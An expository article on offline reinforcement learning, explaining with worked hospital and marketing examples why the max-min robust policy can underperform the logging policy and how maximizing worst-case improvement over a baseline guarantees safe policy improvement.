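# Why maximizing worst-case return can fail to beat the behavior policy

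## Batch learning, uncertain models and three criteria for choosing a policy

Batch (or offline) reinforcement learning means finding a good rule for a sequence of decisions from records of past decisions alone. A common cautious approach is to work out which models of the environment are plausible given the records, then choose the rule with the highest worst-case return across those models. This gives a lower bound on the chosen rule's performance, but it doesn't compare that rule with the one that produced the records, and in some problems the chosen rule does worse. Maximizing the worst-case gain over the existing rule instead prevents this whenever the true model is among the plausible ones.

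### The setting

Suppose a hospital treats patients who have the same illness with one of two drugs, A or B, chosen each week. It has years of charts showing each patient's condition, the drug the physicians chose and the patient's condition a week later. The hospital wants a better treatment rule but cannot experiment on patients to find one. A company with records of its marketing is in the same position. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) argue in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* that most real-life problems have this form, because experiments in the real environment are often unsafe, illegal or costly.

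The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$ (here mild, moderate, severe, recovered and dead), a set of actions $A$ (the two drugs), a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the current state and action are all one needs to predict the next state. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Its return in a model $M$, in the standard definition that Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, also uses, is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

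$$J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,M}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\,\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward in week $t$, which equals $r(s,a,s')$ if action $a$ takes the patient from state $s$ to state $s'$ that week. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so a healthy week now counts for more than a healthy week next year. For simplicity, we assume that the hospital knows the rewards and is uncertain only about the transition probabilities.

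The logging policy, or behavior policy, is the policy that produced the data, which in the hospital is whatever the physicians were doing. The baseline policy $\pi_B$ is the one that a new policy must not perform worse than. In the hospital the baseline is current practice, so the two policies are the same as long as the charts were also produced under current practice. They differ if, say, the hospital adopted a national guideline last month and all its charts are older than that.

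Write $M^*$ for the true model, which nobody observes. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, call a policy $\pi$ safe if its true return is no lower than the baseline's:

$$J_{M^*}(\pi) \ge J_{M^*}(\pi_B)$$

The inequality compares averages, so a safe policy may still harm some patients whom current practice would have helped. The hospital also cannot be certain that the inequality holds, because it has only a finite number of charts. The practical goal, called safe policy improvement, is to find a policy that satisfies the inequality with high probability, up to a stated tolerance. Similarly, Steier (2025) says in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying, at a stated confidence, that it improves on the status quo.

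### From charts to a set of plausible models

The simplest way to use the charts is to count transitions. If $N(s,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ was taken in state $s$, the estimate $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the fraction of those times in which the next state was $s'$. The model with these estimates is the nominal model, $\hat M$, and one could compute the best policy for it.

Suppose the charts contain 400 weeks in which a moderately ill patient received drug A and 4 in which such a patient received drug B, and that all four patients on B improved. In the nominal model drug B then works every time, and the nominal optimum may well switch every moderately ill patient to B because of four charts. Optimizing makes this kind of error more likely, since it favors actions that happen to look better in the data than they are. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision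 Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, observe that optimal policies can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which in practice are often far from accurate. Petrik and colleagues bound the distance between the nominal optimum and the true one, but their bound grows with the largest model error at any state and action, and it does not establish whether the policy is safe.

Drug B poses a problem of coverage, which is how well the data represent the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Yin and colleagues list the assumptions that theorists make about coverage, from strong to weak. Under uniform coverage, the logging policy has some chance of visiting every reachable state and trying every action there. Single-policy coverage requires only that it sometimes visit each state and action that one particular optimal policy would visit. The concentrability coefficient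 is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the new policy would take an action in a state and how often the logging policy did. Giving B to all moderately ill patients means using it in that state about 100 times as often as the physicians did. According to Steier, when the coefficient is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions. The logging policy's own coefficient is 1, so the charts are always better evidence about current practice than about a departure from it.

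A confidence bound turns the counts into a statement about error. Petrik and colleagues measure the error at each state and action by the $L_1$ distance, the sum over next states of the absolute difference between true and estimated probability. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every state and action satisfies

$$\sum_{s'} \left|P^*(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\right| \le e(s,a), \qquad e(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)} \log \frac{|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

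A 2003 inequality by Weissman and colleagues bounds the probability of an $L_1$ error of $\epsilon$ or more after $N$ independent samples by $(2^{|S|}-2)\,e^{-N\epsilon^2/2}$. Setting $\epsilon = e(s,a)$ brings this probability below $\delta/(|S||A|)$ for each state-action pair, so the probability of such an error in any pair is at most $\delta$. The error bound $e(s,a)$ shrinks as $N$ grows because chance deviations in individual samples tend to cancel more completely when more samples are averaged. It shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

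With five states, two drugs and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound for drug A in moderately ill patients (400 samples) is about 0.21, which allows roughly 10 percentage points of probability to move from good outcomes to bad ones. For drug B (4 samples) the bound is about 2.09, which excludes nothing because two probability distributions can never be more than 2 apart. Even certain death remains in the set, although the four patients who improved contradict it, because this general-purpose bound is loose when samples are few.

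The uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contains every model whose transition probabilities are within $e(s,a)$ of the estimates at every state and action. The true model is in $\mathcal{U}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

### Rectangular sets and the adversary

The worst case is often pictured as a game. The hospital announces its policy, and an adversary, often called Nature, sees it and picks the model in $\mathcal{U}$ that gives it the lowest return. In the set just described, the adversary picks the transitions for each state and action independently, so a pick at one state and action doesn't limit its later picks. This property is called (s,a)-rectangularity because the set is a product of separate pieces, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) describes it as "a form of an independence assumption".

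The attraction is computational. With a rectangular set, the highest worst-case value $v(s)$ from each state satisfies a recursion much like the ordinary one for MDPs, with a minimum inserted:

$$v(s) = \max_{a} \; \min_{P(\cdot \mid s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

The inner minimum ranges over the plausible transitions for that one state and action, so an algorithm can work through the states one at a time. Grand-Clément shows that for general uncertainty sets, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose independently across states but may require it to link its choices for different actions in the same state.

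Rectangularity also makes the worst-case estimate more pessimistic. Suppose drug B fails mainly when the local bacteria are resistant to it. Then its failure rates in moderate and severe patients rise and fall together, and many combinations of rates in the rectangular set could never occur. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) argues that rectangular sets can be very conservative when the transitions depend on common underlying factors, as they do in many applications. Iyengar had already conceded that the assumption is not always appropriate.

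### Three criteria

Given the set $\mathcal{U}$, there are at least three reasonable things to optimize. The max-min policy has the highest worst-case return:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} \; J_M(\pi)$$

Maximizing worst-case improvement subtracts the baseline's return in the same model before taking the minimum:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} \; \left[J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_B)\right]$$

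Minimax regret ignores the baseline. It compares the policy with $\pi^*_M$, the best policy for each model:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{M \in \mathcal{U}} \; \left[J_M(\pi^*_M) - J_M(\pi)\right]$$

The max-min idea comes from statistics. Abraham Wald proposed in 1939 that a statistician unwilling to assign prior probabilities to the possible states of the world should choose the procedure with the smallest maximum expected loss (Giocoli, 2011, *From Wald to Savage*). After von Neumann and Morgenstern published their book on game theory in 1944, Wald recast the problem as a zero-sum game against Nature. Treating loss as negative return turns his rule into the max-min criterion. Satia and Lave studied MDPs with uncertain transitions in 1973, but the modern theory dates from two 2005 journal articles, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, which both built uncertainty sets from statistical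 confidence regions. Max-min then became the default, and *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, a 2013 conference paper, notes that most robust methods for these problems had concentrated on it.

Minimax regret goes back to Leonard Savage's reading of Wald in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (Savage, 1951). Savage measured an act's loss as its shortfall from the best act available in the same state of the world. His later book, *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first edition 1954), has a section on loss "as opposed to negative income" and another on the confusion between the two. In the notation above, negative income is $-J_M(\pi)$ and loss is $J_M(\pi^*_M) - J_M(\pi)$, so he had in mind the confusion between max-min and minimax regret. Savage ended up advocating neither. In the preface to the 1972 edition he put minimax rules among the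 "ill-founded" devices of statistics, preferring personal probabilities. The hospital would then assign a probability to each plausible model and maximize the average return. His objection also applies to worst-case improvement, and it has force wherever the physicians can agree on such probabilities. Worst-case criteria are for situations where they can't agree, or where a regulator would not accept the probabilities they chose.

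Worst-case improvement is the most recent of the three criteria in this form. Petrik and colleagues proposed it in 2016 for problems with an existing policy to protect. They called it minimizing robust baseline regret, where regret is improvement with its sign reversed.

### When the criteria agree, and when they part

All three have the same shape. Each looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} \; \left[J_M(\pi) - b(M)\right]$$

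where the benchmark $b(M)$ is zero for max-min, $J_M(\pi_B)$ for worst-case improvement and $J_M(\pi^*_M)$ for minimax regret. If the hospital knew the true model, $\mathcal{U}$ would contain that model alone and $b(M)$ would be a single number. Subtracting the same number from every policy's score leaves their order unchanged, so all three criteria would pick the ordinary optimal policy.

When the set contains more than one model, the benchmark can differ between models, and then it affects which model counts as the worst. Suppose the charts are consistent with severe cases being far more lethal than estimated, whichever drug the patient receives. Returns in that model are very low under any policy, so max-min gives it a lot of weight and may accept lower returns in every milder model for a small gain there. Under worst-case improvement, the same model matters only if the new policy does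 badly there compared with current practice. If the two policies treat severe patients alike, the extra deaths lower both returns and largely cancel in the difference.

This disagreement requires uncertainty about the baseline's return. Petrik and colleagues prove that if the transitions under the baseline's actions are known exactly, maximizing worst-case improvement reduces to max-min, because $J_M(\pi_B)$ is the same in every plausible model. A hospital with a very large archive of its current practice would be close to this case, but most hospitals have less data, especially on rare conditions.

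What each criterion guarantees follows from a line or two of algebra, assuming that $M^*$ lies in $\mathcal{U}$. For worst-case improvement, the baseline is itself one of the candidate policies and scores exactly zero, so the winning policy scores zero or more. Its improvement in the true model is at least as large as its worst-case improvement, and the policy is therefore safe. For the max-min policy, call it $\pi_{mm}$, the corresponding argument gives

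$$J_{M^*}(\pi_{mm}) \;\ge\; \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} J_M(\pi_{mm}) \;\ge\; \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} J_M(\pi_B)$$

This guarantee holds, but its last term is the baseline's worst-case return, and safety requires the new policy to earn at least the baseline's true return. If the baseline earns 40 in reality and 30 in the worst plausible model, the inequality allows the max-min policy to earn as little as 30. Such losses do occur in small problems that can be solved by hand.

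Minimax regret isn't safe either. Even if the baseline policy is optimal in the true model, minimax regret can select a policy that has some regret there because it has less in other models. That policy will perform worse than the baseline.

One possible repair to max-min is to adopt its policy only if that policy's worst-case return exceeds the baseline's best-case return. This separate-bounds test guarantees safety, but it compares the new policy's return in one model with the baseline's return in another, and the two models cannot both be true. Petrik and colleagues point out that when the model errors are large, even the baseline may fail the test against itself.

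## Two small problems in which the max-min policy loses to the logging policy

The max-min policy can lose to the logging policy even when there is only one decision to make. With one state and one step, a policy is a choice of action, or a probability for each action, and its return is its expected reward.

### Problem A: two models and two drugs

Suppose an infection is so rare that the hospital's charts leave two models plausible. In $M_1$, the local bacteria are susceptible to the drug physicians now prescribe, and in $M_2$ they are resistant to it. Current practice, which is both the logging policy and the baseline, earns a return of 10 in $M_1$ and 2 in $M_2$. An older drug works poorly on both strains and earns 3 in both models.

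| | Return in $M_1$ | Return in $M_2$ | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Older drug | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Older drug minus current practice | −7 | +1 | −7 |

The max-min policy is to use the older drug, because its worst-case return is 3, compared with 2 for current practice. Mixing the two drugs doesn't change this. If a fraction $q$ of patients receives the older drug, the return is $10 - 7q$ in $M_1$ and $2 + q$ in $M_2$. The return in $M_2$ is never higher than in $M_1$, so it is the worst case, and it is largest at $q = 1$. The hospital therefore switches every patient, which gains 1 if $M_2$ is true and loses 7 if $M_1$ is true.

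Maximizing worst-case improvement keeps current practice. The improvement is $-7q$ in $M_1$ and $+q$ in $M_2$, so the worst case is $-7q$, which the hospital maximizes by setting $q = 0$.

Minimax regret gives a mixture. Current practice is the best policy in $M_1$ and the older drug is the best in $M_2$, so the regret is $7q$ in $M_1$ and $1 - q$ in $M_2$. Raising $q$ increases one and reduces the other, and the larger of them is smallest where they are equal:

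$$7q = 1 - q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{1}{8}$$

The minimax-regret policy gives one patient in eight the older drug, and its regret is 0.875 in either model. To illustrate why minimax regret favors mixtures, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives an example in which two actions have equal worst-case regret and randomizing between them halves it. But in $M_1$ the mixture earns 9.125 and current practice earns 10, so the minimax-regret policy can also do worse than current practice. Its loss is an eighth of the max-min policy's, which fits the usual defense of minimax regret. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) prefers the criterion because it avoids the "ultra-pessimism" of max-min.

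The max-min policy fails in $M_1$ because uncertainty lowers current practice's score from 10 to 2, so the older drug only has to beat 2. But if $M_1$ is true, the patients are already getting 10, whether or not the hospital can prove it, and a safe policy has to match that. In the game against Nature, the adversary responds to current practice by choosing $M_2$, so max-min never involves comparing the two drugs in $M_1$.

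Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2022) warn in *ARMOR* that the policy with the best worst case might not outperform the baseline when deployed. They attribute this to data that do not cover everything the baseline does, either because there are too few records or because a different policy produced them.

A hospital that could not survive a return of 2 should choose the older drug. A hospital that instead assigned probabilities to the two models, as Savage recommended, would keep current practice whenever it gave $M_1$ a probability above 1/8. The sizes of the gain and the loss also matter, and they can favor max-min. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) has an example with two plausible models in which the max-min action gives up at most 0.02 in one model and avoids a loss of 1 in the other. If the riskier action in that example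 were current practice, maximizing worst-case improvement would keep it, because a certain loss of even 0.02 in one plausible model rules out the switch. Both criteria depend only on a minimum, so neither weighs a large gain in one model against a small loss in another.

### A thousand records of two offers

The hospital's two models were simply given, but plausible models usually come from data. Suppose a company sent each of 1,000 customers one of two offers, chosen at random. It sent offer 1 to 900 customers, of whom 50% bought something, and offer 2 to 100 customers, of whom 58% did. The logging policy is a mixture of 90% offer 1 and 10% offer 2. If the estimates are right, it earns

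$$0.9 \times 0.50 + 0.1 \times 0.58 = 0.508$$

purchases per customer.

Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around each average. For $N$ independent outcomes between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is more than $w$ away from the true mean is at most $2e^{-2Nw^2}$. To be 95% confident in both intervals at once, the company can allow each of them a 2.5% chance of error. Setting $2e^{-2Nw^2} = 0.025$ and solving for $w$ gives the half-width:

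$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\log 80}{2N}}$$

| | Records | Average | Half-width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 1 | 900 | 0.50 | 0.049 | 0.451 | 0.549 |
| Offer 2 | 100 | 0.58 | 0.148 | 0.432 | 0.728 |

The uncertainty set contains every pair of purchase rates within these intervals. The worst case for any mixture has both rates at their lower bounds, so the max-min policy puts all its weight on the offer with the higher lower bound. This is the lower-confidence-bound rule for a multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state and several actions. It is the standard example of caution with logged data, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to introduce the subject.

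Here the rule sends everyone offer 1. If the estimates are right, the company then earns 0.50 per customer, 0.008 less than before it analyzed its data. Because the company had seldom tried the offer that sold better, the rule withdrew it from the 10% of customers who were getting it.

Maximizing worst-case improvement returns exactly the logging mixture. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the true purchase rates and $q$ the share of customers who get offer 2. The improvement over the logging policy is

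$$(q - 0.1)(\mu_2 - \mu_1)$$

In the uncertainty set, the difference $\mu_2 - \mu_1$ ranges from $0.432 - 0.549 = -0.117$ to $0.728 - 0.451 = 0.277$. If the company raises $q$ above 0.1, the worst case is that offer 2 is worse, and the improvement is $-0.117\,(q - 0.1)$. If it lowers $q$ below 0.1, the worst case is that offer 2 is better, and the improvement is $-0.277\,(0.1 - q)$. The worst-case improvement is therefore zero at $q = 0.1$ and negative everywhere else. The max-min policy has $q = 0$, so its worst-case improvement is −0.028.

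The minimax-regret policy differs most from the logging policy. Setting the two largest regrets, $0.117q$ and $0.277(1-q)$, equal gives $q \approx 0.70$. The company would then earn about 0.556 if the estimates are right, but about 0.07 less than under the logging policy if offer 2 is as bad as the intervals allow.

The company could have avoided this loss by bounding the logging policy's return directly from all 1,000 purchases, instead of bounding each offer separately. A 95% interval for that return alone has a half-width of 0.043, and its lower bound of 0.465 is higher than either offer's. Random errors in the two averages partly cancel in a mixture, but the worst case in a rectangular uncertainty set has both rates at their lowest together. A max-min rule that included the logging policy as a candidate, with its own interval, would have chosen it, even with all three intervals widened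 to keep the joint confidence at 95%. This repair doesn't help in Problem A, where the difficulty isn't how the hospital built the set.

Separate intervals can reduce the return by far more than 0.008. *Is Offline Decision Making Possible with Only Few Samples?* (Zhang, Zhai and Zanette, 2024) simulates a problem with 10,000 actions and one record of each. Half of the actions were good, with rewards spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The rest were bad, with normally distributed rewards (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5). The logging policy chose uniformly at random and earned 0.5, while the lower-confidence-bound rule earned 0.

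That result was almost inevitable. Every action had one record and the same interval width, so subtracting the width didn't change the order of the actions, and the rule picked the action with the highest single reward. A good action can't produce a reward above 1.5. A bad action does so about once in 740 draws, so about seven of the 5,000 bad actions should exceed 1.5. The highest reward in the data therefore nearly always comes from a bad action.

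Zhang and colleagues' own method earned 0.92 on the same data. It starts from the logging mixture and considers changes within various distances of it. For each distance, it finds the change that looks best in the data and subtracts a high-probability bound on how much of the apparent gain could be noise. It then uses the distance with the largest remainder. This is called relative pessimism because the method optimizes a lower bound on the difference in return from a reference policy. The lower-confidence-bound rule is absolutely pessimistic, since it optimizes a lower bound on the return itself.

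Zhang and colleagues designed the 10,000-action problem to make the lower-confidence-bound rule fail, and they gave their relative method the noise level. In a less extreme problem, with 1,000 actions whose means rose evenly from near 0 to 1, the rule averaged 0.718 over eight runs and the relative method averaged 0.725. A uniform logging policy would earn about 0.5, so the rule usually beats it. But the rule's worst run earned 0.239, less than half of what the logging policy earns, while the relative method's worst run earned 0.658.

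### How much the max-min policy can lose

The earlier guarantee, that the max-min policy earns at least the baseline's worst-case return, also limits its shortfall:

$$J_{M^*}(\pi_B) - J_{M^*}(\pi_{mm}) \;\le\; J_{M^*}(\pi_B) - \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} J_M(\pi_B)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the baseline. It is the baseline's true return minus its worst-case return, and the max-min policy can lose no more than that. In Problem A, if $M_1$ is true, the limit is $10 - 2 = 8$ and the actual loss is 7. If the older drug earned 2.01 in both models instead of 3, max-min would still choose it and the hospital would lose 7.99, so no smaller limit holds in general. If $M_2$ is true, the limit is zero, because the baseline's true return is its worst-case return. For the two offers, the logging policy's worst-case return is $0.9 \times 0.451 + 0.1 \times 0.432 \approx 0.449$, so the limit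 is about 0.059 if the estimates are right, well above the actual loss of 0.008.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* derives the same inequality for bandits and concludes more generally that a policy that maximizes a lower bound on return can fall short of any other policy by at most the amount the bound underestimates that other policy's return. This is usually a point in favor of max-min, since it can compete with any policy the data cover well, even when they cover the rest poorly. Zhang and colleagues show that, with high probability, the shortfall against any one action is at most the width of that action's interval, so four times as many records of the baseline halve the possible loss. Large losses are therefore likely only when data on the baseline are poor, as with the treatment of a rare infection or a new guideline that no chart yet reflects.

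The limit falls to zero when the baseline has the same return in every plausible model, which is also when the two criteria choose alike. Petrik and colleagues assumed known transitions under the baseline to prove this, but it is enough to know the return. Suppose the company's accountants can establish from years of sales totals that the logging policy earns exactly 0.508, although the totals don't show who got which offer. Every plausible model must now satisfy $0.9\mu_1 + 0.1\mu_2 = 0.508$, and a policy that sends offer 2 to a share $q$ of customers earns

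$$0.508 + (q - 0.1)(\mu_2 - \mu_1)$$

The intervals still allow either offer to be the better one, so every $q$ other than 0.1 has a worst case below 0.508. The max-min policy is therefore now the logging mixture, $q = 0.1$. With the accountants' figure, the criterion no longer understates the baseline's return, although the figure gives no information about which offer is better.

In Problem A, current practice has a different return in each model, so a hospital that knew this return would know which model was true.

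Minimax regret can do worse than the baseline even when the baseline's return is known. *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) cites a 2009 result by the economist Jörg Stoye on choosing between an existing treatment with a known success rate $p$ and a new one whose success rate is completely unknown. Minimax regret gives the new treatment to a share $1 - p$ of the population. If the existing treatment works for 60% of patients, 40% of them receive the new one. If the new treatment never works, the overall success rate falls from 60% to 36%. Max-min and worst-case improvement would both keep everyone on the existing treatment.

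### Losing by changing, and never changing

An organization that uses max-min can fail in two ways, and guarding against one makes the other more likely. It can deploy the max-min policy without comparing it with the baseline, and get worse results than the baseline would have given. Or it can require a test against the baseline before deployment, and find that no policy ever passes.

A hospital that switches to the older drug and loses 7 may never find out. It will observe a return of 3, which both models predict, so the new returns can't show which model is true. If it had kept its current practice, a return near 10 or near 2 would have shown which. Reanalyzing the old charts with the older drug as the baseline won't reverse the decision either. Xie and colleagues prove that no policy has a higher return than the max-min policy in every plausible model. If one did, its worst-case return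 would also be higher, which contradicts the definition of max-min. Here, going back to the former practice would gain 7 in $M_1$ but lose 1 in $M_2$, so maximizing worst-case improvement over the baseline keeps the older drug, even if adopting it was a mistake.

The usual protection is to compute the max-min policy and deploy it only if it passes the separate-bounds test against the baseline. The test rejects the older drug, whose worst-case return of 3 is below the 10 that current practice may be achieving. But suppose a combination of drugs has a return of 11 in $M_1$ and 4 in $M_2$. It is better than current practice in both plausible models, and both max-min and worst-case improvement select it. The test rejects it too, because 4 is less than 10, so the hospital continues with a worse treatment.

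Decision theorists have studied both kinds of comparison as descriptions of how people choose. Under Truman Bewley's rule, a person leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every theory they consider possible, which is the condition for a positive worst-case improvement. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) illustrates this rule with a new medical treatment. Its twofold preferences require the option's worst expected outcome to exceed the status quo's best, as the separate-bounds test does. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) shows that, for the same set of scenarios, twofold preferences are more conservative than Bewley's, so they leave more choices undecided.

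The two offers show how much this conservatism costs in data. Suppose the company keeps collecting records in the same proportions and the averages stay at 0.50 and 0.58. The half-widths shrink, and each rule eventually sends everyone offer 2:

| Rule | Records needed before it switches to offer 2 |
|---|---|
| Max-min, with no test | about 1,500 |
| Worst-case improvement | about 6,100 |
| Max-min, with the separate-bounds test | about 8,300 |

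With 4,000 records, the max-min policy would earn 0.58 if the estimates are right, while a company maximizing worst-case improvement would still be earning 0.508. The company gives up the difference because the intervals are still wide enough that offer 2 could be slightly worse than offer 1, in which case the max-min policy would earn up to 0.017 less than the logging policy.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes a similar rule that is common in clinical research. Researchers treat one arm of a trial as the status quo and recommend keeping it unless a test rejects the hypothesis that the innovation is no different. A standard test at the 5% level would not reject that hypothesis with the company's first 1,000 records but would with about 1,600. This rule switches much sooner than worst-case improvement because the test directly estimates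 the error in the difference between the offers. Worst-case improvement instead uses a set that combines two loose intervals, and it takes the worst case in both.

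## The 2016 robust-regret study: a two-state example, a website grid and battery trading

The separate-bounds test stops the hospital in Problem A from making a bad switch, but it also rejects a combination of drugs that is better in both plausible models. Petrik and colleagues proposed maximizing worst-case improvement to avoid such rejections. They argue that the usual way of making max-min safe is too conservative, and support this with one example solved by hand and two simulations. Their paper has no worked example in which the max-min policy does worse than the baseline.

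### Problem B: a better policy that fails the test

The example has two states. In the first, the baseline's action earns a reward of 0 and a new policy's action earns 1. Both actions lead to the second state, where the two policies act identically. The reward there is either $10/\gamma$ or $-10/\gamma$, and the data don't show which. It arrives one step later, so it is discounted by $\gamma$ and adds 10 or −10 to the return. A hospital would face this problem if it had two ways to prepare patients for an operation and knew that one was slightly better, but had no idea whether the operation itself helped or harmed them.

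| | Return if the operation helps | Return if it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| New policy minus baseline | +1 | +1 |

The new policy returns 1 more than the baseline whichever model is true, so its worst-case improvement is 1 and the hospital should adopt it. The separate-bounds test rejects the new policy because the policy's worst-case return, −9, is lower than the baseline's best-case return, +10.

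The acceptance test causes this failure, not the robust optimization. The test evaluates the new policy in the model where the operation harms and the baseline in the model where it helps. The new policy's worst-case return is −9 and the baseline's is −10, so the new policy is also the max-min policy, and a hospital that adopted it without any test would gain 1.

The loss can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the better preparation is worth $c$ and the operation contributes $K$ or $-K$. The new policy passes the test only if $c - K > K$, so the hospital forgoes any gain smaller than $2K$. With $c = 1$, the hospital would have to narrow the range of the operation's value from ±10 to less than ±0.5. If the range shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ records, this requires about 400 times as many records, all about a step that both policies share.

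In *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015), the same three researchers, Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, assumed that the baseline's return was known, because a company usually has enough data on its own strategy to estimate it accurately. One of their methods accepts the max-min policy if its worst-case return exceeds the baseline's known return. The 2016 paper doesn't make this assumption, so its threshold is the highest return the baseline could have.

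Knowing the baseline's return would not fix the test in Problem B. If the hospital knew that current practice earned 10, it could infer that the operation helps and that the new policy would earn 11. The 2015 test would still compare −9 with 10, because it uses the known return only as a threshold and not to remove models from the uncertainty set. In the problem of the two offers, the accountants' figure helped because it also ruled out models.

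### The inequality behind the test

The test is safe, and a short derivation shows both why and how much it gives away. In any model $M$ of the uncertainty set, the new policy earns at least its worst-case return and the baseline earns at most its best-case return. Subtracting one from the other gives a lower bound on the improvement in $M$. The bound is the same for every $M$, so it also holds in the model where the improvement is smallest:

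$$\min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} \left[J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_B)\right] \;\ge\; \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} J_M(\pi) \;-\; \max_{M \in \mathcal{U}} J_M(\pi_B)$$

A policy passes the separate-bounds test when the right-hand side is positive, and its worst-case improvement is then positive too. The converse is false, since in Problem B the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is −19.

The two sides are equal when a single model is both the worst for the new policy and the best for the baseline. In Problem A that model is $M_1$, because the older drug earns the same in both models, and both sides are −7.

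With a rectangular set, the two sides are also equal whenever the policies have no uncertain state-action pair in common, because the adversary can then pick bad transitions for one policy and good transitions for the other. The test is therefore too strict only when the two policies rely on some of the same uncertain transitions. This is the usual situation for a cautious organization. A policy that changes current practice in only a few states shares most of its transitions with the baseline, and the test counts the uncertainty about all of those shared transitions against it twice.

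### The safety proof and what it leaves open

Let $\pi_S$ be a policy that maximizes worst-case improvement, and suppose that the true model $M^*$ is in the uncertainty set. Then

$$J_{M^*}(\pi_S) - J_{M^*}(\pi_B) \;\ge\; \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} \left[J_M(\pi_S) - J_M(\pi_B)\right] \;\ge\; \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} \left[J_M(\pi_B) - J_M(\pi_B)\right] = 0$$

Optimality matters only in the second inequality, so any policy whose worst-case improvement is zero or more is safe, even if a better one exists.

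A safe policy may still be far from the best one. Petrik and colleagues bound its shortfall from $\pi^*$, the optimal policy for the true model, by the smaller of two quantities. One is the baseline's own shortfall. The other is

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\bar e(\pi^*) + \bar e(\pi_B)\right)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward and $\bar e(\pi)$ is the average of the error bound $e(s,a)$ over the states and actions that $\pi$ visits in the true model, with early visits counting for more. Their bound for the nominal optimum depends on the largest error anywhere, so this one is better when the data are good in the places that matter.

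However, the bound doesn't favor worst-case improvement over the separate-bounds test. Petrik and colleagues prove the same bound for the max-min policy with the test and a fallback to the baseline, although the two methods choose differently in Problem B. The bound is also very loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1. In their battery problem $\gamma$ is 0.9999, and the expression above falls below the largest conceivable difference between two returns only if the two average errors add up to less than about 0.0001. Getting errors that small with the general confidence bound on transition probabilities would take billions of observations of each price level. In practice, then, the bound guarantees only that the policy does no worse than the baseline.

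The 2016 study uses a problem with two actions to show that the bound can't be tightened in general, and this problem also favors max-min. Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline earns 1 in the true model and 2 in the other plausible model, while the alternative earns 3 and 2. The alternative's worst-case improvement is 0, the same as the baseline's, so a rule that maximizes worst-case improvement may keep the baseline and forgo a gain of 2. Max-min selects the alternative because its worst-case return is 2, compared with 1 for the baseline.

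### Why the exact problem is hard

The policy with the largest worst-case improvement may have to randomize. Petrik and colleagues show this with two plausible models, in which the baseline earns 2 and 1:

| | Return in first model | Return in second model | Worst-case improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First alternative | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second alternative | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Either alternative, with equal probability | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

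Each alternative improves on the baseline in only one model, so neither guarantees a gain. Choosing between them at random gains 0.5 in both models.

Finding the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline is also NP-hard, even with a rectangular set. A hospital with two plausible models can compute each policy's return in both. But if 30 state-action pairs each have two possible transition distributions, a rectangular set contains more than a billion models. Max-min doesn't require listing them, because the lowest return for a single policy can be found state by state. Worst-case improvement depends on the difference between the new policy's return and the baseline's under the same transitions. Where both policies use a transition, lowering the new policy's return can conflict with raising the baseline's, and the best compromise in one state depends on the compromises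 in the others.

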